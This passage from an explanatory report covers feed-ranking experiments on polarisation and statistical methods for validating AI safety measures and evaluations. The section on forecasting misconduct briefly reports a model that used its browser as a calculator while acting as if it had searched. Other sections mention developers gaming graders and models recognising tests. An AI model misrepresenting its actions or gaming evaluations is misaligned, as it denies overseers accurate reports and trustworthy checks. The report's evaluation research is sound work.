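- how extreme their ideology was
- how closely their views on issues, on social groups and on candidates matched that ideology (three measures)
- whether they took their own party's side on election misconduct, on the electoral system and on respect for election norms (three measures)

None of the eight measures changed measurably. Seven of the estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth, for candidates and vote choice, was 0.056 in the unwanted direction but was not statistically significant. The researchers calculated that their sample was large enough to detect a change of 0.019 standard deviations in affective polarisation. They also ran 272 tests for effects in subgroups, such as people with extreme views, and found none.

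Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw, and people also hear about politics from friends and television. Years of earlier Facebook use may already have had their effect. Adding like-minded posts might also do more harm than removing them does good, but for ethical reasons the researchers did not test this.

### A feed in order of time

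*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a companion experiment that replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook. After three months, their political attitudes had not changed significantly.

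Around the election, Meta made temporary emergency changes to its feed ranking to limit false claims about voter fraud. In a 2024 response to the study, Bagchi and colleagues argued that the comparison group therefore saw less misinformation than Facebook's ranking would normally have shown them.

This criticism seriously weakens the experiment as evidence that Facebook's usual ranking protects people from misinformation. It matters less for the results on attitudes. The usual ranking might have affected attitudes more than the emergency version did, but the criticism isn't evidence that it would have. The criticism applies less to the experiment on like-minded sources because both of its groups used ranked feeds.

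### Fewer hostile posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, looked at what posts said instead of who had posted them. *Science* published the final version in 2025. The researchers did not need X's cooperation, because 1,256 of its users agreed to install a browser extension that rearranged their feeds:

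1. The extension intercepted each batch of about 35 posts before the user saw it.
2. A small classifier picked out the political posts.
3. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, checked each of these for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to working with the other side. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile.
4. In one experiment, the system moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it inserted extra hostile posts from the user's own side.

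The experiments took place in the summer of 2024. Each lasted ten days, and the feeds changed only in the last seven. The table compares people whose feeds changed with people whose feeds stayed the same. It shows warmth towards the other party in degrees on the thermometer, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
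| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth, rated while using the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Warmth, rated after the experiment | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |

The intervals for the final ratings almost reach zero, so the true effects could be tiny. But the two experiments support each other, since warmth rose when people saw fewer hostile posts and fell when they saw more. The participants' ratings are also independent of GPT-3.5's judgements, unlike Wehner and Fritz's toxicity results, which came from using one classifier throughout. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect of the extension, so few can have guessed what answer the researchers hoped for.

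People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported feeling less angry and sad while reading, but not when they looked back on the week in the final survey. The changes had no significant effect on how much people used X or how often they shared and liked posts. Hostile posts did not attract more reactions than other political posts, which casts some doubt on the idea that ranking favours hostility itself. It may instead favour political posts, many of which are hostile.

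Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so they don't know how long the effect lasted. They studied only Democrats and Republicans who used X in a web browser and whose feeds were at least 5% political. They measured feelings, not political conduct such as threats or violence.

### Experiments published in 2026

Stray and colleagues ran a longer test with 9,386 people, from September 2024 to February 2025. Their extension changed feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X together. They compared ordinary feeds with five alternatives, two of which used scores from Jigsaw's Perspective API. Jigsaw partly funded those two.

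Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees. Two of the alternatives had significant effects on their own. One moved constructive posts up and toxic posts down (−0.042), and the other added news from a politically balanced list of sources (−0.044). The experiment was too small to show that these two worked better than the other three.

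The effect on polarisation could be due to chance, because polarisation was one of ten main outcomes and the result was significant only at the 5% level. All five alternatives had effects in the same direction, but the researchers compared them with the same control group, and an unusually hostile control group would produce that pattern too. Stray and colleagues also compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found, although the two figures measure different things. Part of the 1.5 came from people feeling less warmth towards their own party, whereas the 2.1 consists only of increased warmth towards the other party.

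Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking by randomly assigning 4,965 users to the ranked feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Switching the ranking on or off did not change affective polarisation. However, people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions on current issues by 0.12 standard deviations, and those who switched the other way did not move back.

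The researchers think this is because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following them after leaving that feed. That might explain why a chronological feed didn't change policy views in the 2020 experiment. It can't explain why dislike of the other party stayed the same, because turning the ranking on didn't affect that either.

Another experiment ran on Bluesky, a smaller network, in the eight weeks around the 2024 election. Northwestern University (2026) reports that a feed designed to maximise engagement amplified hostile political posts, and that a redesigned feed reduced this without making the platform less enjoyable. In the published reviews of Brady's *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), one referee objected that measuring what people see only checks whether the algorithm does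 what its designers intended. Another warned that the planned sample could detect a change in attitudes of 0.10 standard deviations, but that such experiments usually produce much smaller changes. The experiment is therefore better evidence about exposure to hostile posts than about hostility itself.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Platform | Length | What changed | Dislike of the other party |
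|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook | 3 months | A third fewer posts from like-minded sources | No measurable change |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | 3 months | Newest posts first | No measurable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | 7 weeks | Ranking switched on or off | No measurable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | 1 week | Fewer or more hostile posts | Fell with fewer, rose with more |
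| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit, X | 6 months | Five alternative rankings | Fell slightly |

Sample size doesn't explain the pattern. Nyhan and colleagues had more than twice as many participants as Stray and colleagues, and by their own calculation could have detected an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found.

A better choice of intermediate might explain it. Moving like-minded sources down the feed hardly affected hostile posts, since the share of uncivil posts fell by only 0.34 percentage points. On X, hostile posts made up about 10.6% of the feed, so a 91% cut removed about 9.7 points. If warmth rises in proportion to the hostile posts removed, each point is worth

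$$\frac{2.11}{9.7} \approx 0.22 \text{ degrees},$$

and the change on Facebook should have raised warmth by $0.34 \times 0.22 \approx 0.07$ degrees. The experiment that added hostile posts implies a steeper slope of about one degree per point, which would still give only a third of a degree on Facebook. Nyhan and colleagues would probably have missed an effect of either size. Their null result is therefore what we would expect if hostile posts matter and like-minded sources don't. The calculation is rough, though, because Facebook's definition of "uncivil" differs from GPT-3.5's test for hostility.

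The hostile posts on X were all political, so moving them down also made people's feeds less political. Piccardi and colleagues had no comparison group in which they moved down the same number of civil political posts, so the benefit could have come from seeing less politics. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, adding balanced news seemed to work as well as moving toxic posts down. Hostile posts may be one of several causes of polarisation. The evidence for hostile posts as an intermediate is much weaker than the evidence for LDL cholesterol, which predicted the effects of several quite different treatments.

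The effect of timing is harder to assess. Nyhan and colleagues thought attitudes might be especially hard to shift during a contentious election, but Stray and colleagues found a small shift during the next one. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, briefly changing one source of information rarely moves stable attitudes. This could reasonably explain the null results, but Piccardi and colleagues saw a change after only a week.

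The platform can't be the whole explanation, because two experiments on X had different results, but it may still matter. Political posts made up 32% of what participants in the hostile-post experiments saw on X, far more than on Facebook, which gave the researchers more to change. Stray and colleagues changed three platforms at once, so they can't tell which of them affected people's attitudes.

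The Facebook researchers surveyed people while their feeds were still different, which rules out the explanation that they waited too long to ask. Measuring feelings immediately doesn't reliably show an effect either. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's account of the experiment by Stray and colleagues, reports no significant effects on the questions people answered inside their feeds.

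To separate the remaining explanations, researchers would need to randomly give some people fewer like-minded sources, others fewer hostile posts and others fewer political posts of any kind, all on one platform and over the same period. None of these five experiments did that.

### Whether warmer feelings mean less political harm

People worry about polarisation mainly because it might lead to violence, intimidation or a refusal to accept election results. A thermometer rating is only a proxy for those harms, and perhaps not a good one. Stray and colleagues found less polarisation but no significant change in support for partisan violence or in empathy for the other side. The drop in polarisation may have been too small to affect either. Support for violence may also depend on other things, and the researchers acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether affective polarisation increases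 it. Support for violence was also measured by survey, and most people who express it never attack anyone.

Researchers calculate polarisation as the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party, so it can also fall without anyone liking their opponents more. If someone rates their own party at 70 and the other at 20, and later rates them at 60 and 20, the gap shrinks from 50 to 40 only because they like their own party less. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, people also became warmer towards the other party, and their trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

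Both teams that found an effect express it as years of rising polarisation. American polarisation has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year, so a fall of 1.5 degrees reverses about two and a half years of the increase. The effect sounds larger in years than as 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. An average also provides little evidence about the few people who might become violent, just as the chatbot trials provided little about suicidal users.

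A measure of polarisation can also miss other political effects. X's ranking changed some users' views on policy and on the war in Ukraine without a detectable change in affective polarisation. People will disagree about whether that was harmful, but a company that monitored only polarisation wouldn't know it had happened. People who used the alternative feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 standard deviations), mainly when the researchers added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

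All these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals, and changing everyone's feed could have a different effect. Stray and colleagues expect a larger one, because less polarised people share less polarising material, and because politicians and journalists would adapt to a feed that rewarded constructive posts. But people who profit from outrage might learn to phrase it in ways that a classifier doesn't recognise. Members of the team are now building similar feeds for Bluesky, where users will be able to choose them. That will show whether people want such feeds, but it won't establish whether the feeds reduce hostility, since the people who choose them may be less hostile to begin with.

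## How to test whether a safety measure can stand in for harm

Five very different feed experiments are too few to show how well a fall in hostile posts predicts a fall in polarisation. A company that updates its chatbot every week could collect much better evidence by running a randomised experiment on each update. It would eventually have hundreds of cases showing how an update changed both a safety measure and the outcome for users. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, explains how a company could use such a record to decide which new updates it can release based on the measure alone.

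### Four meanings of "valid"

People who call an automatic test valid may mean any of four things:

| Validity | What it means | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Per output | The grader judges individual replies correctly | Agreement with human graders |
| Across systems | Models with better scores are better models | Agreement between a benchmark and people's preferences |
| Per user | An update affects users only through the measure | The measure and the outcome for the same users |
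| Per intervention | Updates that improve the measure more also improve the outcome more | The effects of many past updates on both |

A company deciding whether to release an update needs validity per intervention (the trial-level association), because the other kinds of validity can mislead it. Graders and human experts might agree that an update makes a support agent's replies more accurate, even though the replies become so long that customers give up reading them. A benchmark that separates strong models from weak ones may also fail to identify the better of two consecutive versions.

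Validity per user is Prentice's criterion. Schultzberg uses two constructed examples to prove that it is independent of validity per intervention. In one, every update raises the measure by 1 or 2 points and affects users only through the measure, so the criterion holds. But the increase helps users under half of the updates and hurts them under the other half. For instance, longer answers might help when an update adds explanations and hurt when it adds padding. An update that raises the measure by 2 points therefore still has a 50% chance of making users worse off.

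In the other example, each update changes the measure and the outcome by the same average amount, so the average change in the measure perfectly predicts the average change in the outcome. But each user's reading also contains random noise unrelated to that user's outcome. Because of this noise, knowing which version a user had helps predict the outcome even when the reading is known, so Prentice's criterion fails.

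Validity per user is also hard to check. A company usually scores sample replies before release and observes real users afterwards, so it doesn't have both measurements for the same person. Researchers also can't find out whether the people whose readings improved most benefited most, because each person gets only one version at a time. Even infinitely many trials would not show this, as Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*. Trials do show the average effect of each update, which is all that validity per intervention requires.

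### Predicting the outcome from the measure

Suppose an update truly changes the measure by $\tau_S$ and the outcome by $\tau_Y$. The squared correlation between these effects, across many updates, is

$$R^2 = \frac{\text{Cov}(\tau_S,\tau_Y)^2}{\text{Var}(\tau_S)\,\text{Var}(\tau_Y)}.$$

It is 0 if there is no linear relationship and 1 if the measure predicts the outcome perfectly. For a new update with an observed change of $x$, the predicted effect on the outcome is

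$$m(x) = \mu_Y + \frac{\text{Cov}(\tau_S,\tau_Y)}{\text{Var}(\tau_S)+\sigma_S^2}\,(x-\mu_S),$$

where $\mu_S$ and $\mu_Y$ are the average effects of past updates and $\sigma_S$ is the standard error of the new test result. A noisier test makes the fraction smaller, which pulls the prediction towards the average. The formula assumes that the effects follow a bell curve and that the new update comes from the same population as the old ones.

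Schultzberg illustrates this with invented numbers for his customer-support agent. The measure is the share of test replies that a grader passes, and it is used to predict the outcome, the share of customers whose problem goes away. Past updates changed the measure by an average of 0.5 percentage points (standard deviation 2) and the outcome by an average of 0.05 points (standard deviation 0.3). With a true $R^2$ of 0.6, each extra point on the measure predicts an extra 0.09 points on the outcome.

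The company would not see the 0.6, because it only has estimates of each effect. With a standard error of 1 point for the test and 0.3 points for the experiment on users, the squared correlation between the estimates is about

$$\frac{2^2}{2^2+1^2}\times\frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2+0.3^2}\times 0.6 = 0.8\times 0.5\times 0.6 = 0.24.$$

A team that trusted the 0.24 might abandon a useful measure. To avoid this, the team can subtract the variance due to noise before calculating the correlation. In simulations with 200 past updates, a true value of 0.5, and noise as large as the real variation, the estimate averaged 0.13 without the correction and 0.53 with it. Corrected estimates were still typically off by about 0.17.

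The correction requires a standard error for every result, but AI researchers often don't report one. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### How many decisions the measure can settle

Suppose the company releases an update without an experiment only if the chance that it fails to help users is at most 10%, and drops one without an experiment only if the chance that it would help is at most 10%. In the example, the company can release updates that gain at least 2.94 points on the test and drop those that lose at least 3.02. It would release 14% of updates and drop 6% this way. The table shows how these results depend on the true $R^2$.

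| True $R^2$ | Gain needed for release | Released | Dropped | Still need an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 3% | Under 1% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 14% | 6% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27% | 16% | 57% |

Even with an excellent measure, therefore, most updates still need an experiment. A more precise test helps somewhat, because halving its standard error lowers the required gain from 2.94 to 2.36 points.

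The rule limits how often an update fails to help, but not how much damage a failure does. A 10% risk of more overdoses is much worse than a 10% risk of slightly slower service, so a company worried about injuries should also ask how bad the outcome could be.

### Choosing which past updates to compare

An association found among one kind of update may not hold for another, just as LDL cholesterol predicted the benefit of drugs that act through LDL receptors but not of CETP inhibitors. Pooling two kinds of update can also create a strong association that exists in neither. This can happen when rewritten instructions tend to lower both the measure and the outcome, while new models tend to raise both. Schultzberg constructs a case in which $R^2$ is zero within each of two groups and 0.81 when they are combined.

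Two other mistakes make a measure look better than it is:

- **Using the same conversations for the measure and the outcome.** Chance then pushes both estimates in the same direction. In one simulation, this raised an apparent $R^2$ from 0.6 to 0.86.
- **Keeping only updates that passed an earlier check.** The noise correction can then subtract more variation than the data contain. In one example, a true value of 0.6 comes out as 1.

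More data on old kinds of update can't confirm that a safety measure will stand in for harm under a new kind. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) study experiments that replace human participants with language models. They conclude that past data can show that a surrogate's assumptions are false but can't confirm them for a truly novel treatment. The promise of such surrogates is therefore "least justified precisely where it would be most beneficial".

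### When the grader favours one version

Schultzberg's example grader passes 90% of good replies and fails 95% of bad ones. If those rates are the same before and after an update that raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%, the measured gain is 1.7 points instead of 2.0.

Now suppose the new version writes in a style the grader likes less, so that the grader passes only 87% of its good replies. The pass rate was

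$$0.90\times 0.63 + 0.05\times 0.37 = 58.55\%$$

and becomes

$$0.87\times 0.65 + 0.05\times 0.35 = 58.30\%.$$

A real gain of 2.0 points now looks like a loss of 0.25. If the company knew only that the grader's accuracy might differ by up to 3 points between versions, the true change could be anything from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2.

The error can also favour the new version. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tests whether superficial features, such as apologies, sway language models that grade safety. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request. If a grader rates answers as safer because they contain an apology, an update that makes a chatbot apologise more could improve its score without making it safer.

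Human labels can correct the error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a sample of human-labelled replies to estimate how often the grader passes good replies ($q_1$) and fails bad ones ($q_0$). If the observed pass rate is $\hat p$, the corrected share of good replies is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

A company comparing two versions needs labelled replies from both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction estimated on one model may not hold for another. The labelling could be expensive. By a standard sample-size calculation, the company would need about 1,400 good replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the grader's pass rate from 90% to 87%.

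### Why some releases need a random audit

Once a company relies on the measure alone to decide which updates to release, it no longer learns how those updates affect users. The measure can then stop predicting the outcome without anyone noticing, especially if developers are finding ways to get better scores from the grader.

Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 updates in each period. From the seventh period on, large gains on the test no longer helped users. The company kept releasing about 19 updates per period without experiments, and 31% of them failed to help users, although its rule was supposed to keep that share below 10%. It still ran experiments on updates with middling test results, but monitoring those experiments revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

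The solution is to choose some of the would-be releases at random and run experiments on them anyway. When the simulated company audited 40% of them, it detected the break in 96% of simulations, typically within three or four periods. The number of bad releases after the break fell from 59 to 23. An audit does not have to delay a release, because the company can give most users the update and keep a small random group on the old version. The audited updates have to be chosen at random because staff might otherwise audit only the ones they already doubt, and so learn little about the rest.

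### A test on real headlines

Schultzberg also applied the method to real data from Upworthy, a media website that showed visitors different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. He had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Across 183 headline changes, the corrected $R^2$ between the effects on clarity and clicks was 0.023. The rule required a clarity gain of 134 points to release a headline without an experiment. Because the scale had only 100 points, every change needed an experiment.

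Noise can't explain the weak result, because it would have shrunk the correlation by only about a third. But the grader scored clarity while the outcome was clicks, and readers may click on a headline because it withholds the point. The result therefore shows that a precise measure can be useless for a particular outcome, but not that language models are bad at predicting clicks.

### Forecasts of misconduct in real use

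OpenAI has tested part of this chain for its own safety measures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. They used an automatic grader to count instances of 20 kinds of bad behaviour in these replies, then used the same grader to count them in real conversations after the new model's release.

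The researchers compared this method with OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. The usual test did so 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This comparison covers only the kinds of disallowed content in the usual test. Across all 20 kinds of behaviour, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

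Its predictions of the actual rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model. The worst error involved a model that used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

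This is good evidence that a test can predict how a model will behave in ordinary use. However, the grader's mistakes could affect both the forecast and the result, and nobody checked what happened to the users.

### Rare harms

An experiment must be very large to measure a change in a rare outcome well. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 ends in serious harm, and a typical update changes that rate by a fifth. With 100,000 conversations on each version, the company would expect about ten cases of harm on each. The update would add or remove about two cases, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of four or five. If the true $R^2$ were 0.6 and the test were as precise as in Schultzberg's example, the company would observe an $R^2$ of about 0.08.

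Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a developer must run about 3,700 tests on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved the old one's harm rate of 1%. The number of tests needed is inversely proportional to the harm rate, so detecting a halving from one in 10,000 would take about 370,000 tests on each model.

Setting an upper bound on one model's harm rate takes fewer tests. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. This falls below 5% once $n$ reaches about $3/p$. The table shows how many tests without harm are needed to support each conclusion.

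| Conclusion | Rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is below this level (95% confidence) | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds that the rate is half this level, not this level, rise tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The same odds rise a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions. A model that passed them all could still have a harm rate of up to one in 701. In a service with a million conversations a month, up to about 1,400 could be harmful.

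Even that limit is optimistic. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one safely will probably handle the others too. If prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts provide only as much information as about 150 independent ones. The limit also applies only to situations like those in the test.

Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 tests. That limit may be too low for automatic tests, since Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations. It is more realistic for tests in which a person must check whether each reply would cause harm.

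### From benchmark scores to estimated exposure

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found few attempts to calibrate scores against real outcomes. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result was a pass or failure rate. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their categories.

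As a first step, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often the situation arises in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate. In a public collection of chatbot conversations, 0.05% of requests were about self-harm and 0.14% involved hate. Multiplying these gives an estimated bad reply in about 1 in 90,000 conversations for self-harm and 1 in 15,000 for hate. The estimated rate for hate is therefore about six times the rate for self-harm, although the failure rates differ by a factor of only 2.2.

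Potential harm also depends on how many people use a system. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate replies equally often (12.5%) in scenarios about suicide attempts. Yu and colleagues estimated 14 times as much potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. These are estimates of exposure, based partly on assumptions about how often teenagers ask for such help, not counts of teenagers who were harmed.

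### Designs that companies could use

A company can measure outcomes without withholding an update for long. It can give the new version to a random share of users first, or release it to regions or business customers in a random order. People still waiting for the update are the comparison group. A staggered release can detect harms that appear within weeks, but not those that appear after everyone has the update. In social networks, where one person's feed affects what others post, the company should randomize whole communities instead of individuals.

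The comparison should include everyone assigned to each version, even people who later stopped using the product. Otherwise, an update that drove distressed users to a less careful chatbot could look like a success. The company would need to contact some of the people who left, for example through a survey they had agreed to in advance.

Held-out measures are cheaper. Human experts could grade replies without knowing which version of the system produced them, or a second classifier trained on different data could score them. Developers will need to replace such a measure if they start tuning the system to it.

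Incident follow-up means finding out what happened after a conversation or task. For an AI agent, staff could check whether files are missing or whether customers had to undo its work. For a chatbot, they could ask users who have consented to be contacted what happened. Staff should also follow up on random samples of unflagged conversations.

These samples have to be large. In the invented example where a chatbot's worst conversations went unflagged, the harm rate among unflagged conversations doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the company would need to follow up about 18,500 unflagged conversations from each version. It could follow up fewer if it sampled risky subjects, such as medicines, more heavily and then weighted the results to match ordinary use. Williams and colleagues suggest the same approach for finding rare misconduct.

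### Catastrophic harms

These tests don't work for the harms that worry people most. Nobody can wait for several catastrophes to learn which safety measure predicts them, or randomly give some users a model that might help them build a biological weapon. Developers therefore can't estimate a trial-level association between a safety measure and the harm itself. They may still have good reasons to lower the measure as a precaution, but they can't infer from the drop how much the risk has fallen.

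Developers can improve the indirect evidence. Kaur shows that a skilled attempt to make a model misbehave can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a team of testers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts with a harm rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much. To know the 90% figure, the team must first try its methods on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and developers almost never report such a check. The evidence is also weaker if the model recognises the test.

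Another approach is to study people doing safe tasks that resemble dangerous ones. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only ordinary tools such as web search, and with the model working alone. If people with the model do five times as well as people without it, the "uplift" is 5. Uplift is closer to actual harm than a count of dangerous replies is, because a reply adds little danger if people could easily have found the same information elsewhere.

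The safe task is a surrogate too, and Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to check how well it predicts performance on similar tasks. They suggest requiring an $R^2$ above 0.25, which could leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained. Researchers would then have to assume that the relationship extends to the dangerous task, because they can't safely test whether it does.
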